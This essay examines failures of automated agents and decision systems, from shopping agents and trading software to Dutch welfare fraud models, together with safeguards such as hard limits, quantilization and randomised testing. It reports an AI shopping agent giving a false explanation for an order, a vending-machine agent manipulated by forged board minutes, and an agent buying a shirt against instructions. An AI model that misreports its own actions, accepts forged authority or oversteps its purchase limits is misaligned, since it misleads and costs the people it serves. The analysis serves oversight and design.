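In November 2026 an analyst named Matt Smith asked an AI agent to do his weekly shopping, and it had four packs of 18 eggs delivered to his home. Heute, an Austrian newspaper, reports that when Smith asked why, the agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note explaining why it chose four. It then suggested that it had misread a line on the shopping list. Because the list had no line for eggs, the agent concluded that it had added them for no reason.

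Smith called the order a hallucination, and it may have been one, but a spurious correlation could also have produced it. Eggs are on many shopping lists, so an agent completing a typical weekly shop might add them even if nobody asked. The cause could also have been a software fault that repeated an order for one pack four times, or a button on the shop's page that offered a multiple pack. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the published account contains no evidence for one over another.

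The agent's apology doesn't help us choose between them either, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from whatever text is available to it. This agent gave two accounts in a row, and the first was false. Its admission that it could find no reason was at least consistent with the list.

Rerunning the order would be more informative. Smith could give the agent the same list fifty times, stopping it each time before it paid, and count the eggs. He could then change one thing at a time by removing his past orders, hiding the shop's suggestions, or starting from an empty basket. If the eggs disappeared only when the suggestions were hidden, the suggestions would be the cause. If the eggs turned up once in fifty runs whatever he changed, the order was probably a rare random error, and a limit on quantities would be more useful than an explanation.

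## Spending limits, sanity checks and stop mechanisms

A *hard limit* is a rule outside the agent that blocks any action above a set size, price or rate, even if nobody predicted or understands the mistake behind it. For example, a shopping agent limited to one pack of eggs cannot buy four, whether the cause is a spurious correlation, a software fault or a misread list. A *sanity check* tests whether a proposed action is plausible before the agent carries it out, which takes more judgement. The best-known failures that show the need for these controls were not caused by spurious correlations, and the controls work best against failures with such other causes.

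### A biology book for $23.7 million

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen writes that in 2011 his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Two sellers were using programs that set prices by looking at each other. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, so as to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the second program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen's guess is that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the other copy if a customer ordered one, which would explain the margin. Either rule could have worked against a seller with a fixed price. Together,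 they multiplied both prices every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, a $100 book passes $1,000 after ten days and $23 million after 52. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second program then set its price at $134.97.

Eisen noticed that neither program had a sanity check, and almost any check would have worked. A rule capping the price of a new copy at five times that of the cheapest used one would have kept both prices below $180. The sellers lost little by asking for millions, but a buying agent told to get a new copy at the lowest price, with no spending limit, would have paid $1.7 million.

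### Knight Capital

A year later, a fault at the US broker Knight Capital cost far more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, explains it in detail in the order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that counted how many shares the function had already traded, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

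In July 2012, a technician installed a new program on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The program responded to a signal that had once switched on the old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that signal reached the eighth server, which began trading but could not detect when an order was complete.

In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion short. It eventually lost over $460 million.

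The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would have caught nothing. Knight's price limit kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. At the average pace of that morning, Knight would have passed it in less than a second. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

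Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so engineers looked for the problem while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those as well. A stop mechanism has to let staff halt the system before they know what is wrong with it.

### The market access rule and price bands

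The SEC had already required better controls in its *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, which applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit, has an erroneous price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

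Knight had reviewed its controls under the rule before the accident. In that review, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without assessing what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. SEC (2013), the regulator's announcement, describes the case as the first enforcement of the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

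The controls that the SEC found missing included a comparison between the orders entering the software and the orders leaving it. This sanity check is based on the software's purpose. Millions of orders might be normal for a large broker on a busy day, but they could not be the right response to 212 small ones.

Since 2013, US exchanges have blocked trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% above or below that average during most of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks involved, so these limits might have interrupted some of the trading. They would have done little to stop Knight from buying huge numbers of shares at nearly normal prices.

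### Trades at 250 times the market price

It is risky to rely on undoing an absurd trade afterwards, as the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows. In April 2017, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on Quoine. Without it, the existing offers ran out over six days.

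Some customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, to trade with. Quoine's software valued their positions using the few offers left, calculated that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software could not run without a starting price, so its programmer had included a fallback of 10 bitcoins per ether for when there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received over 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12.

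Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms stated that completed orders were irreversible, and the court held by a four-to-one majority that Quoine had broken its contract (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

Quoine had argued that the customers bought by mistake, which can sometimes make a contract invalid. The majority replied that both sides' programs had done exactly what their programmers intended, and that the customers were wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Even if the mistake had been of the right kind, the court would have considered what B2C2's programmer knew at any point between writing the program and the trades. It would have asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the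 fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The trial judge had found that he never seriously expected anyone to trade at that price.

A price limit on the automatic purchases would have prevented the dispute, although some loans would have stayed open a little longer. The ruling covers only deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The developers of a language-model agent do not write its responses in advance, so it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine if the agent made an absurd offer.

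### Which errors each check can catch

The table compares six checks on an agent's purchases against five kinds of error. The entries are judgements based on the cases above. They assume that the check can block an order, which Knight's $2 million limit could not do.

| Check | Runaway orders (Knight) | Absurd price (Quoine) | Wrong quantity ("boxes" read as "units") | Manipulation | Spurious correlation (the hospital dressing) |
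|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity per order | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Price per item | Partly | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Orders per hour | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Total budget | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Plausibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Agreement with a second model | If it is fast enough | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |

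The vending machine that Anthropic lent to journalists in 2025 shows how manipulation can get past several of these checks. In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter who looked after the machine writes that she had to approve the first version's purchases, but the agent still bought a PlayStation 5, which it then gave away. In the second version, the agent could place orders of up to $80 on its own, and a second model acted as its chief executive. A colleague produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the second model's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The second model first asked for proof but accepted the minutes after discussing the matter with the agent, and everything in the machine became free.

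The $80 limit applied to what the agent bought, so it could not stop the agent from charging customers nothing. It also applied to each order separately, so twelve $80 orders would have used up nearly all of the agent's initial $1,000.

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each model misses 10% of bad orders and the misses are independent, only 1% will get past both. But if both read the same misleading document or records, they may miss nearly the same 10%.

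### The dressing passes every check

The hospital agent that bought an expensive wound dressing for everyone would pass almost all these tests. If the hospital treats its 2,000 patients over a year, extending the dressing to the 1,000 who would have had the ordinary kind adds about 20 patients a week and $600 to the weekly cost. The quantity matches the number of patients, the price is the supplier's usual one, and the agent places one order a week. The product is plausible too, since half the patients already had it. A second model that checked the agent's reasoning against the hospital's records would find the same misleading infection rates.

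Only a budget would reduce the loss. If the hospital allowed $10,000 a year for extra dressings, it would waste $10,000 instead of $30,000. But the agent would still predict that the dressing prevents infections, and it would spend the next year's $10,000 on it too. The limit also restricts good purchases as much as bad ones, so it would have blocked a $30,000 hand-washing programme that worked. And if a hundred hospitals used the same agent with the same limit, they could still waste $1 million a year between them.

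A check on results would work better than a check on orders. The agent predicts an infection rate of 3.6% once everyone has the dressing, or 18 infections among the first 500 patients. The true rate is 6%, so there will be about 30. If the prediction were right, 30 or more infections would occur less than 1% of the time. A rule that suspended the purchase when results were this far from the prediction would probably take effect after about three months, by which time the hospital would have wasted around $7,500.

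Such a rule doesn't reveal the cause, and the agent might blame a bad batch, so the rule should take the decision away from the agent until someone has investigated. It should also restore the hospital's previous orders, because stopping all purchases would leave the wards without dressings.

Some harmful mistakes would never trigger the rule, because the predictions come true, as they did in the radiotherapy example. To detect these mistakes, the hospital needs to know what would have happened under the other choice.

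### Quantilization

To set a hard limit, someone must decide in advance what is too large or too expensive. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, proposed a more general safeguard called *quantilization* (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). The agent picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary actions, such as those a human buyer might take, instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

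Write D(a) for the probability that an ordinary buyer would take action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer would. The quantilizer keeps the best actions that together make up a share q of ordinary behaviour, and chooses among them in their usual proportions. This makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that the agent's estimates leave out, which is zero or more for every action. Then

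expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a) ÷ q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a hospital's ordinary orders has a hidden defect that costs $50,000 to fix. In the worst case, the defective orders are also the ones the agent rates highest.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a defective order, at worst | Expected hidden cost per order, at worst |
|---|---|---|
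| As an ordinary buyer would | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | $500 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | $5,000 |
| Always the top action | Every time | $50,000 |

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the defect is. The drawback is that the agent usually passes over the option it rates highest, although that option was probably worse than it looked because of the optimizer's curse.

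Carey (2019) finds in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization offers the best guarantee when the agent's estimates may overstate an action's value but can't understate it by much. If they may greatly understate it, either copying people or taking the action with the highest estimated value has a better guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, the software was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forwards, but its score depended on how far the robot leaned forwards. An agent trained to maximise the score made the robot lean over and fall. On all three tasks, quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human attempts did better at the real task than the maximising agents. A quantilizer clearly beat software that copied all the human attempts only at hopping, and only when using the top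 1% of attempts. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task for which the guarantee held in theory.

### When small errors add up

The bound covers a single decision, but an agent that orders every week makes many. Even if the hidden costs simply add up, 1,000 orders from the top 10% could cost $500,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary buying.

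The guarantee for single orders can offer much less protection when the harm depends on a series of orders. Suppose a buyer chooses at random each week among ten equally good glove suppliers, and the agent's estimates put one of them slightly ahead. The buyer would choose that supplier ten weeks in a row about once in 10 billion tries. An agent that picks from the top 10% each week will do so every time. Each order is at most ten times as likely as under the buyer's random choice, but the whole series is 10 billion times as likely. The other nine suppliers could stop serving the hospital as a result, even though every order met the guarantee. MIRI mentions poor behaviour in repeated games as a known weakness of the method.

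The agent could instead choose a whole year's purchasing plan from the top 10% of ordinary plans, which would bring the factor back to ten. However, a hospital has records of thousands of orders but only a few yearly plans, so it would struggle to determine what an ordinary plan looks like. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of the method for sequences of decisions and treats the unknown cost as a penalty added to the agent's reward.

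Quantilization would not have helped with the dressing. Ordinary buyers already gave it to half the patients, so it was a normal action, and the agent would have ranked it at the top. Buying it for everyone wastes $30 per patient, twice the ordinary average of $15, and the bound for the top 10% allows up to ten times that average. As with the pessimistic methods for sepsis treatment, staying close to normal practice gives little protection when the mistake is part of normal practice.

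### Limits on agents that can pay

Proving what the user allowed is a more basic problem for agents that shop for consumers. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer sees only that the agent had permission to use the customer's account, possibly granted weeks earlier. The agent's provider never passed on the instruction not to buy.

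Luitel proposes attaching a record of the task to the agent's requests. The agent's provider turns the user's words into limits that other systems can enforce, such as "no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider then signs the record digitally so that any alteration can be detected. The retailer checks the proposed purchase against the limits before taking payment. Some actions, such as a bank transfer, could require fresh approval from the user.

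Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records, called *mandates*, to show the limits the user approved and what each company saw. According to Luitel, it does not settle how long companies must keep these records or who bears the loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to record their actions in real time. It would not expressly require the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment company to link their records.

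Spending limits and approval thresholds would prevent some unexpectedly expensive purchases. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a start-up founder who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. A rule requiring his approval for anything over $500 would have let him reject the purchase, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

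But a mandate can show that a purchase was within the user's limits, not that it was a good one. In the mock-shop tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as likely to choose a $21 mousepad in the top row as the same mousepad for $10 in the bottom row. Both purchases would comply with a signed mandate for a mousepad costing up to $25. A limit of $12 would have prevented the overpayment, but to set it, the user would have needed to know roughly what mousepads cost.

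### Who bears the loss

Companies differ on who pays for an agent's mistake. *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, by Thubron, reports that the US retailer Target changed its terms to cover purchases through Google's Gemini. If a customer authorises the agent to act for them, its purchases count as "transactions authorized by you". Target does not guarantee that the agent will do what the customer intended, and it makes customers responsible for reviewing what the agent does. Customers can still return goods under the normal policy, though this helps less with spoiled food than with unwanted clothing.

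American Express told CBS News that a new service "will protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error". The service covers purchases made with specified agents, whose identity the company verifies.

If an agent orders the wrong item from Target, the customer has authorised the purchase under Target's terms but might still get the money back from American Express. That depends largely on what counts as an error. Buying a shirt after being told not to buy is an obvious error, and a signed mandate would help to prove it. Paying too much because of a product's place on the page is harder to classify, since the agent bought what the user asked for at a price the user allowed.

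The policies also give companies different reasons to improve the agents. A card company that refunds mistakes loses money on each one, so it has a reason to exclude unreliable agents. A retailer whose customers bear the loss has less reason to do so, although it still pays to handle returns. Both arrangements depend on the customer noticing the mistake. Someone who pays $21 for a mousepad that was also on sale for $10 may never find out, and so wouldn't return it or ask for a refund.

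## Deploying decision agents in public agencies and other high-stakes institutions

A shopper can return an agent's bad purchase, but someone who depends on a public agency usually has nowhere else to go. If software flags a parent as a fraud risk, officials may stop the family's income before anyone has shown that the parent did anything wrong.

### Nationality and Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a risk model to decide which childcare benefit applications needed a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. Developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with ones they had judged incorrect. The software gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors. It approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials, who could not see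 why the score was high.

From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one factor the Dutch tax authorities used was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. They had added it because of what earlier checks had found. In *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data.

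Nationality was a poor proxy for entitlement, since foreigners who live in the Netherlands lawfully can also claim the benefit. The regulator pointed out that the model could have more accurately used whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or another foreigner with a valid residence permit. The link between nationality and errors may also have been a selection effect, because officials who check foreigners more often will find more of their mistakes. Checking a random sample of applications would have shown whether it was. The regulator also objected that the model treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification, and that objection would hold even if the correlation were real.

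Officials also generalised from nationality without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated every Ghanaian applicant, 6,047 people by Amnesty International's count or 6,074 by the regulator's. Even if all 150 had committed fraud, they would have been about 2.5% of those investigated.

Most of the damage came afterwards, when officials suspended benefits and could demand large repayments in one sum for a mistake as small as a missing signature. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years. The model sent officials 100 applications a month, or 7,200 in six years, so it probably did not select most of those families. Removing nationality from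 the model would have left the harsh rules in place.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by predicted risk, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its training data. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

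The journalists changed one characteristic at a time in every person's record and compared the scores. The model flagged people with poor Dutch 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. It flagged a made-up profile of a migrant mother more than five times as often as one of a single Dutch man.

This test measures how an input affects the score, not whether the score is right. Some groups may make more mistakes in their claims, and the city did not release the outcomes the journalists needed to check this. The training data is stronger evidence of a fault. Age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher, but the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample as large as the full training set. Lighthouse Reports warns that a model with so few examples is likely to extrapolate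 from "spurious patterns".

The city had also selected people for the training data in several ways, including random checks, anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups. About half of them had broken a rule, knowingly or not, compared with 21% in a random sample. Suppose the true rate is 21% for both men and women. The city checks 100 women because of tips and finds 50 irregular claims, then checks 100 men at random and finds 21. A model trained on these 200 people will rate women as more than twice as risky, although the whole difference comes from the tips. The way Rotterdam built its data makes a spurious correlation like this very likely, though nobody knows which groups it affected. Language was a different problem because it served as a proxy for a migrant background, which the city later acknowledged was unacceptable.

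Rotterdam found in its own evaluation that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks find irregularities in 21% of people, checks on people the model selected would find them in about 32%, so roughly 680 of every 1,000 people investigated would have broken no rule. Some investigations included home searches. The city suspended the model in 2021, after auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center.

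### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it designed Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can read, consulted outside experts, and tested the model for bias before using it. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports enough information to check the results by group.

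| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of correct applications that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those rates differ, no realistic model can make all four measures equal for both groups, so the city had to choose. It chose to equalize the second, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. However, the rates depend on investigators' judgement, which the city admitted was subjective.

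The city then reweighted the training examples. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the rest. It did the reverse for the other applications. This removed nearly all the difference between the groups on the city's chosen measure.

In mid-2023, Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications with problems.

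The excess of investigations probably arose because the cut-off was too low. More than half the training examples were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. The reversal is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. For instance, if the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the women and 16.4% of the men, the rate for women would be 22% higher, but the difference would be less than two standard errors.

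Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for the pilot, ended it in November 2023. He later said that he could not have justified a system with such bias. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city went back to using its caseworkers. Its own tests had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

Smart Check failed mainly because it learned from a selected group of past cases and from subjective labels. Either could have created spurious correlations, but the published results do not identify one.

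### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, wrote a program to find VA contracts that the government could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. According to ProPublica, the program marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable".

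The program sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. It told the model to spare anything that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how a hospital works or which services the law requires. ProPublica obtained the code and found several kinds of error:

- The model reported that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. In some cases it had copied the wrong number from the page.
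- It marked contracts for internet service because they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care.
- It marked a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. It had found none of the contract's details and assumed that the work was administrative.

The model lacked most of the contract text, misread or invented figures, and followed a badly defined objective. A sanity check would have caught the wrong contract values, since 1,100 contracts at $34 million each would total $37 billion, and public databases already listed the correct amounts. None of these errors requires a spurious correlation, and better causal estimates would not have helped.

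It is uncertain how much harm the tool did. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and the VA described several rounds of review. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of about 76,000 contracts. Cancelling that many at random would have included about 16 of the 2,000 marked contracts, so two dozen matches are weak evidence that the tool decided the outcome. The true overlap may be larger. According to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations and said that the VA's lists were incomplete and contained significant errors.

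### When a good prediction is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues, who used an umbrella and a rain dance to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it, also gave a medical example. Replacing a hip or knee means months of painful recovery before the patient benefits, so the operation is a poor choice for someone who will soon die of something else. To avoid such operations, a doctor mainly needs to predict which patients will die soon. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month after surgery, because the surgery itself might have caused them.

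In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue that decisions about individuals rarely fit this pattern. They examine eight real systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and act on the predictions, in areas such as bail, child protection and lending. They describe seven recurring flaws, including outcomes that are hard to measure or predict, training data that does not match the people affected, and decisions that people cannot contest. They conclude that an institution should have to justify such a system before using it.

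The two papers agree on the mathematics. Kleinberg and colleagues also say that a prediction is enough only under certain conditions, but the papers differ on how often real decisions meet those conditions.

| Condition | Joint replacement | Welfare checks | The hospital dressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision does not change the predicted outcome | Mostly true | True, because the application is already right or wrong | False, because the aim is to prevent infections |
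| The records represent the people the decision will affect | True for patients already considered for surgery | False in Rotterdam and Amsterdam | True |
| The recorded outcome is the one that matters | Mostly true | Doubtful, because it depends on officials' judgement | True |

Welfare checks therefore meet the condition that the dressing example did not. An investigation does not cause the error it finds, so officials need a forecast, not a causal estimate. The error already exists when the check begins, so these checks also fall outside the strict definition in *Against Predictive Optimization*, which covers only future outcomes. Rotterdam's model still failed, because its records made its forecasts poor.

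The disagreement is clearer in bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and another group of colleagues used New York City arrest records to simulate releasing defendants based on predicted risk. They estimated that this could prevent up to 24.7% of crime by defendants awaiting trial without jailing more people. Wang and her co-authors object that such a system considers only release or detention. Someone might miss a court date because they lack transport or a reminder, and predicting that they will miss it doesn't show whether a text message would get them there.

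The case for prediction is strongest when an institution must choose between a few fixed actions and people would otherwise make the same forecast less accurately. Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own biases, so rejecting the model did not give applicants an unbiased process. But an institution that treats its options as fixed may overlook a better one. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city did not build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

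### Testing whether an agent helps

An institution should write down what effect it expects from an agent, how large the effect should be, and when it should appear before deploying the agent. In its pilot, Amsterdam aimed for fewer investigations, a higher share of investigations that found problems, and mistakes that did not fall disproportionately on any group. Because it had set these goals, the city could recognise within months that the pilot had failed.

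The institution can next run the agent without letting it act. Amsterdam did this before its pilot. Investigators rechecked the applications that the model had flagged, but the results had no consequences for the applicants. This test shows whether the agent can handle current cases, but not what effects its actions would have. The purchasing agent that bought the expensive dressing for everyone would have passed, because its forecasts were accurate until it acted on them. With a fraud model, the institution also needs to check a random sample of the people it did not flag, or it won't know how many errors the model misses.

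Testing the action itself requires some people or places, preferably chosen at random, to go without it. If a hospital plans to introduce a change everywhere, it can choose at random which wards start first. It can then compare, within the same month, wards that have started with wards that have not, so that a winter outbreak would affect both groups.

The number of patients needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

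n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The hypothetical hospital's hand-washing programme would reduce infections from 6% to 5% overall, so the required sample size is n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 patients per group. At 2,000 patients a year, the hospital would need more than eight years to reach the total of about 16,300 for both groups, while a hundred such hospitals together would need about a month.

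Testing the programme only on high-risk wards reduces the number of patients needed. The programme works only on those wards, where it reduces infections from 10% to 8%, and a trial there needs about 3,200 patients per group. But a hospital can't easily teach hand-washing for one patient and not the next, so it has to randomise whole wards. This increases the number needed, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If each ward has 100 patients and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.01, the number almost doubles (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99).

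An exaggerated claim costs much less to test than a modest one because the test needs fewer patients. The agent predicted that the dressing would reduce infections from 8.4% to 3.6%. Detecting a difference that large takes about 380 patients per group, or less than five months at one hospital. The dressings for the trial would cost an extra $11,400, compared with $30,000 a year to give them to every patient not already getting them.

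After a successful trial, the institution should keep a small holdout of cases handled without the agent, since an effect can fade as conditions change. eBay learned that its search advertising was losing money only by turning it off in randomly chosen regions. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam couldn't make this kind of comparison during its pilot because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed the same applications as the model.

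The institution also needs to set a stopping rule in advance that specifies which results will end the trial and what will replace the agent. Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If there is no effect, someone who checks five times and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level has about a 14% chance of stopping the trial. Standard methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks.

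### When random assignment is wrong

Doctors generally consider a randomised trial ethical when informed experts are unsure which option is better. Experts were unsure about the dressing, but doctors already knew that pneumonia patients with asthma were in danger, so a trial of prompt hospital care for them would not have met this standard.

Scarcity can also justify random choice. If a programme has 100 places and 300 equally suitable candidates, a lottery is at least as fair as most alternatives, and it lets the institution measure the programme's effect. But an agency can't use a lottery to withhold a benefit that the law guarantees. It can instead randomise the advice by showing the software's score to only some caseworkers, while everyone keeps the same legal rights. It can also limit randomisation to cases where either decision would be reasonable.

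Both random and targeted investigations burden people who have done nothing wrong, but random ones spread the burden evenly. The agency can keep the random checks light, for example by asking for one document instead of visiting someone's home.

Introducing an untested agent everywhere also exposes people to an unknown risk, and it produces less information than a randomised trial. Yet in studies published in 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often objected to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they did not object to applying either one to everyone. An institution should therefore explain why it is randomising, especially to people who cannot opt out.

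### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Most of these systems relied on an official to catch errors. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

In experiments, reviewers often miss bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

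*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested how models that rely on spurious correlations affect clinicians' diagnoses. In the study, 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians working alone were 73% accurate. Seeing a normal model's predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and seeing a biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3. The researchers also tested images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, which were supposed to reveal this kind of fault. With these images added to the biased model's predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the improvement over the predictions alone could have been chance.

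Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. They were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling a score required a supervisor's approval.

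The Dutch benefits officials had no explanation of the score. VA staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an email that predated Lavingia's tool limited their defense to 255 characters. In such conditions, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that the recommendation was right. An institution can test its review process by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It has to remove the errors they miss before anyone acts on them.

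### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Whoever deploys such a system must have it overseen by people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and the law specifically mentions the tendency to trust automated output too much. Public bodies must also assess how the system will affect people's rights before using it, tell people when it is used on them, and explain its role in a harmful decision if asked.

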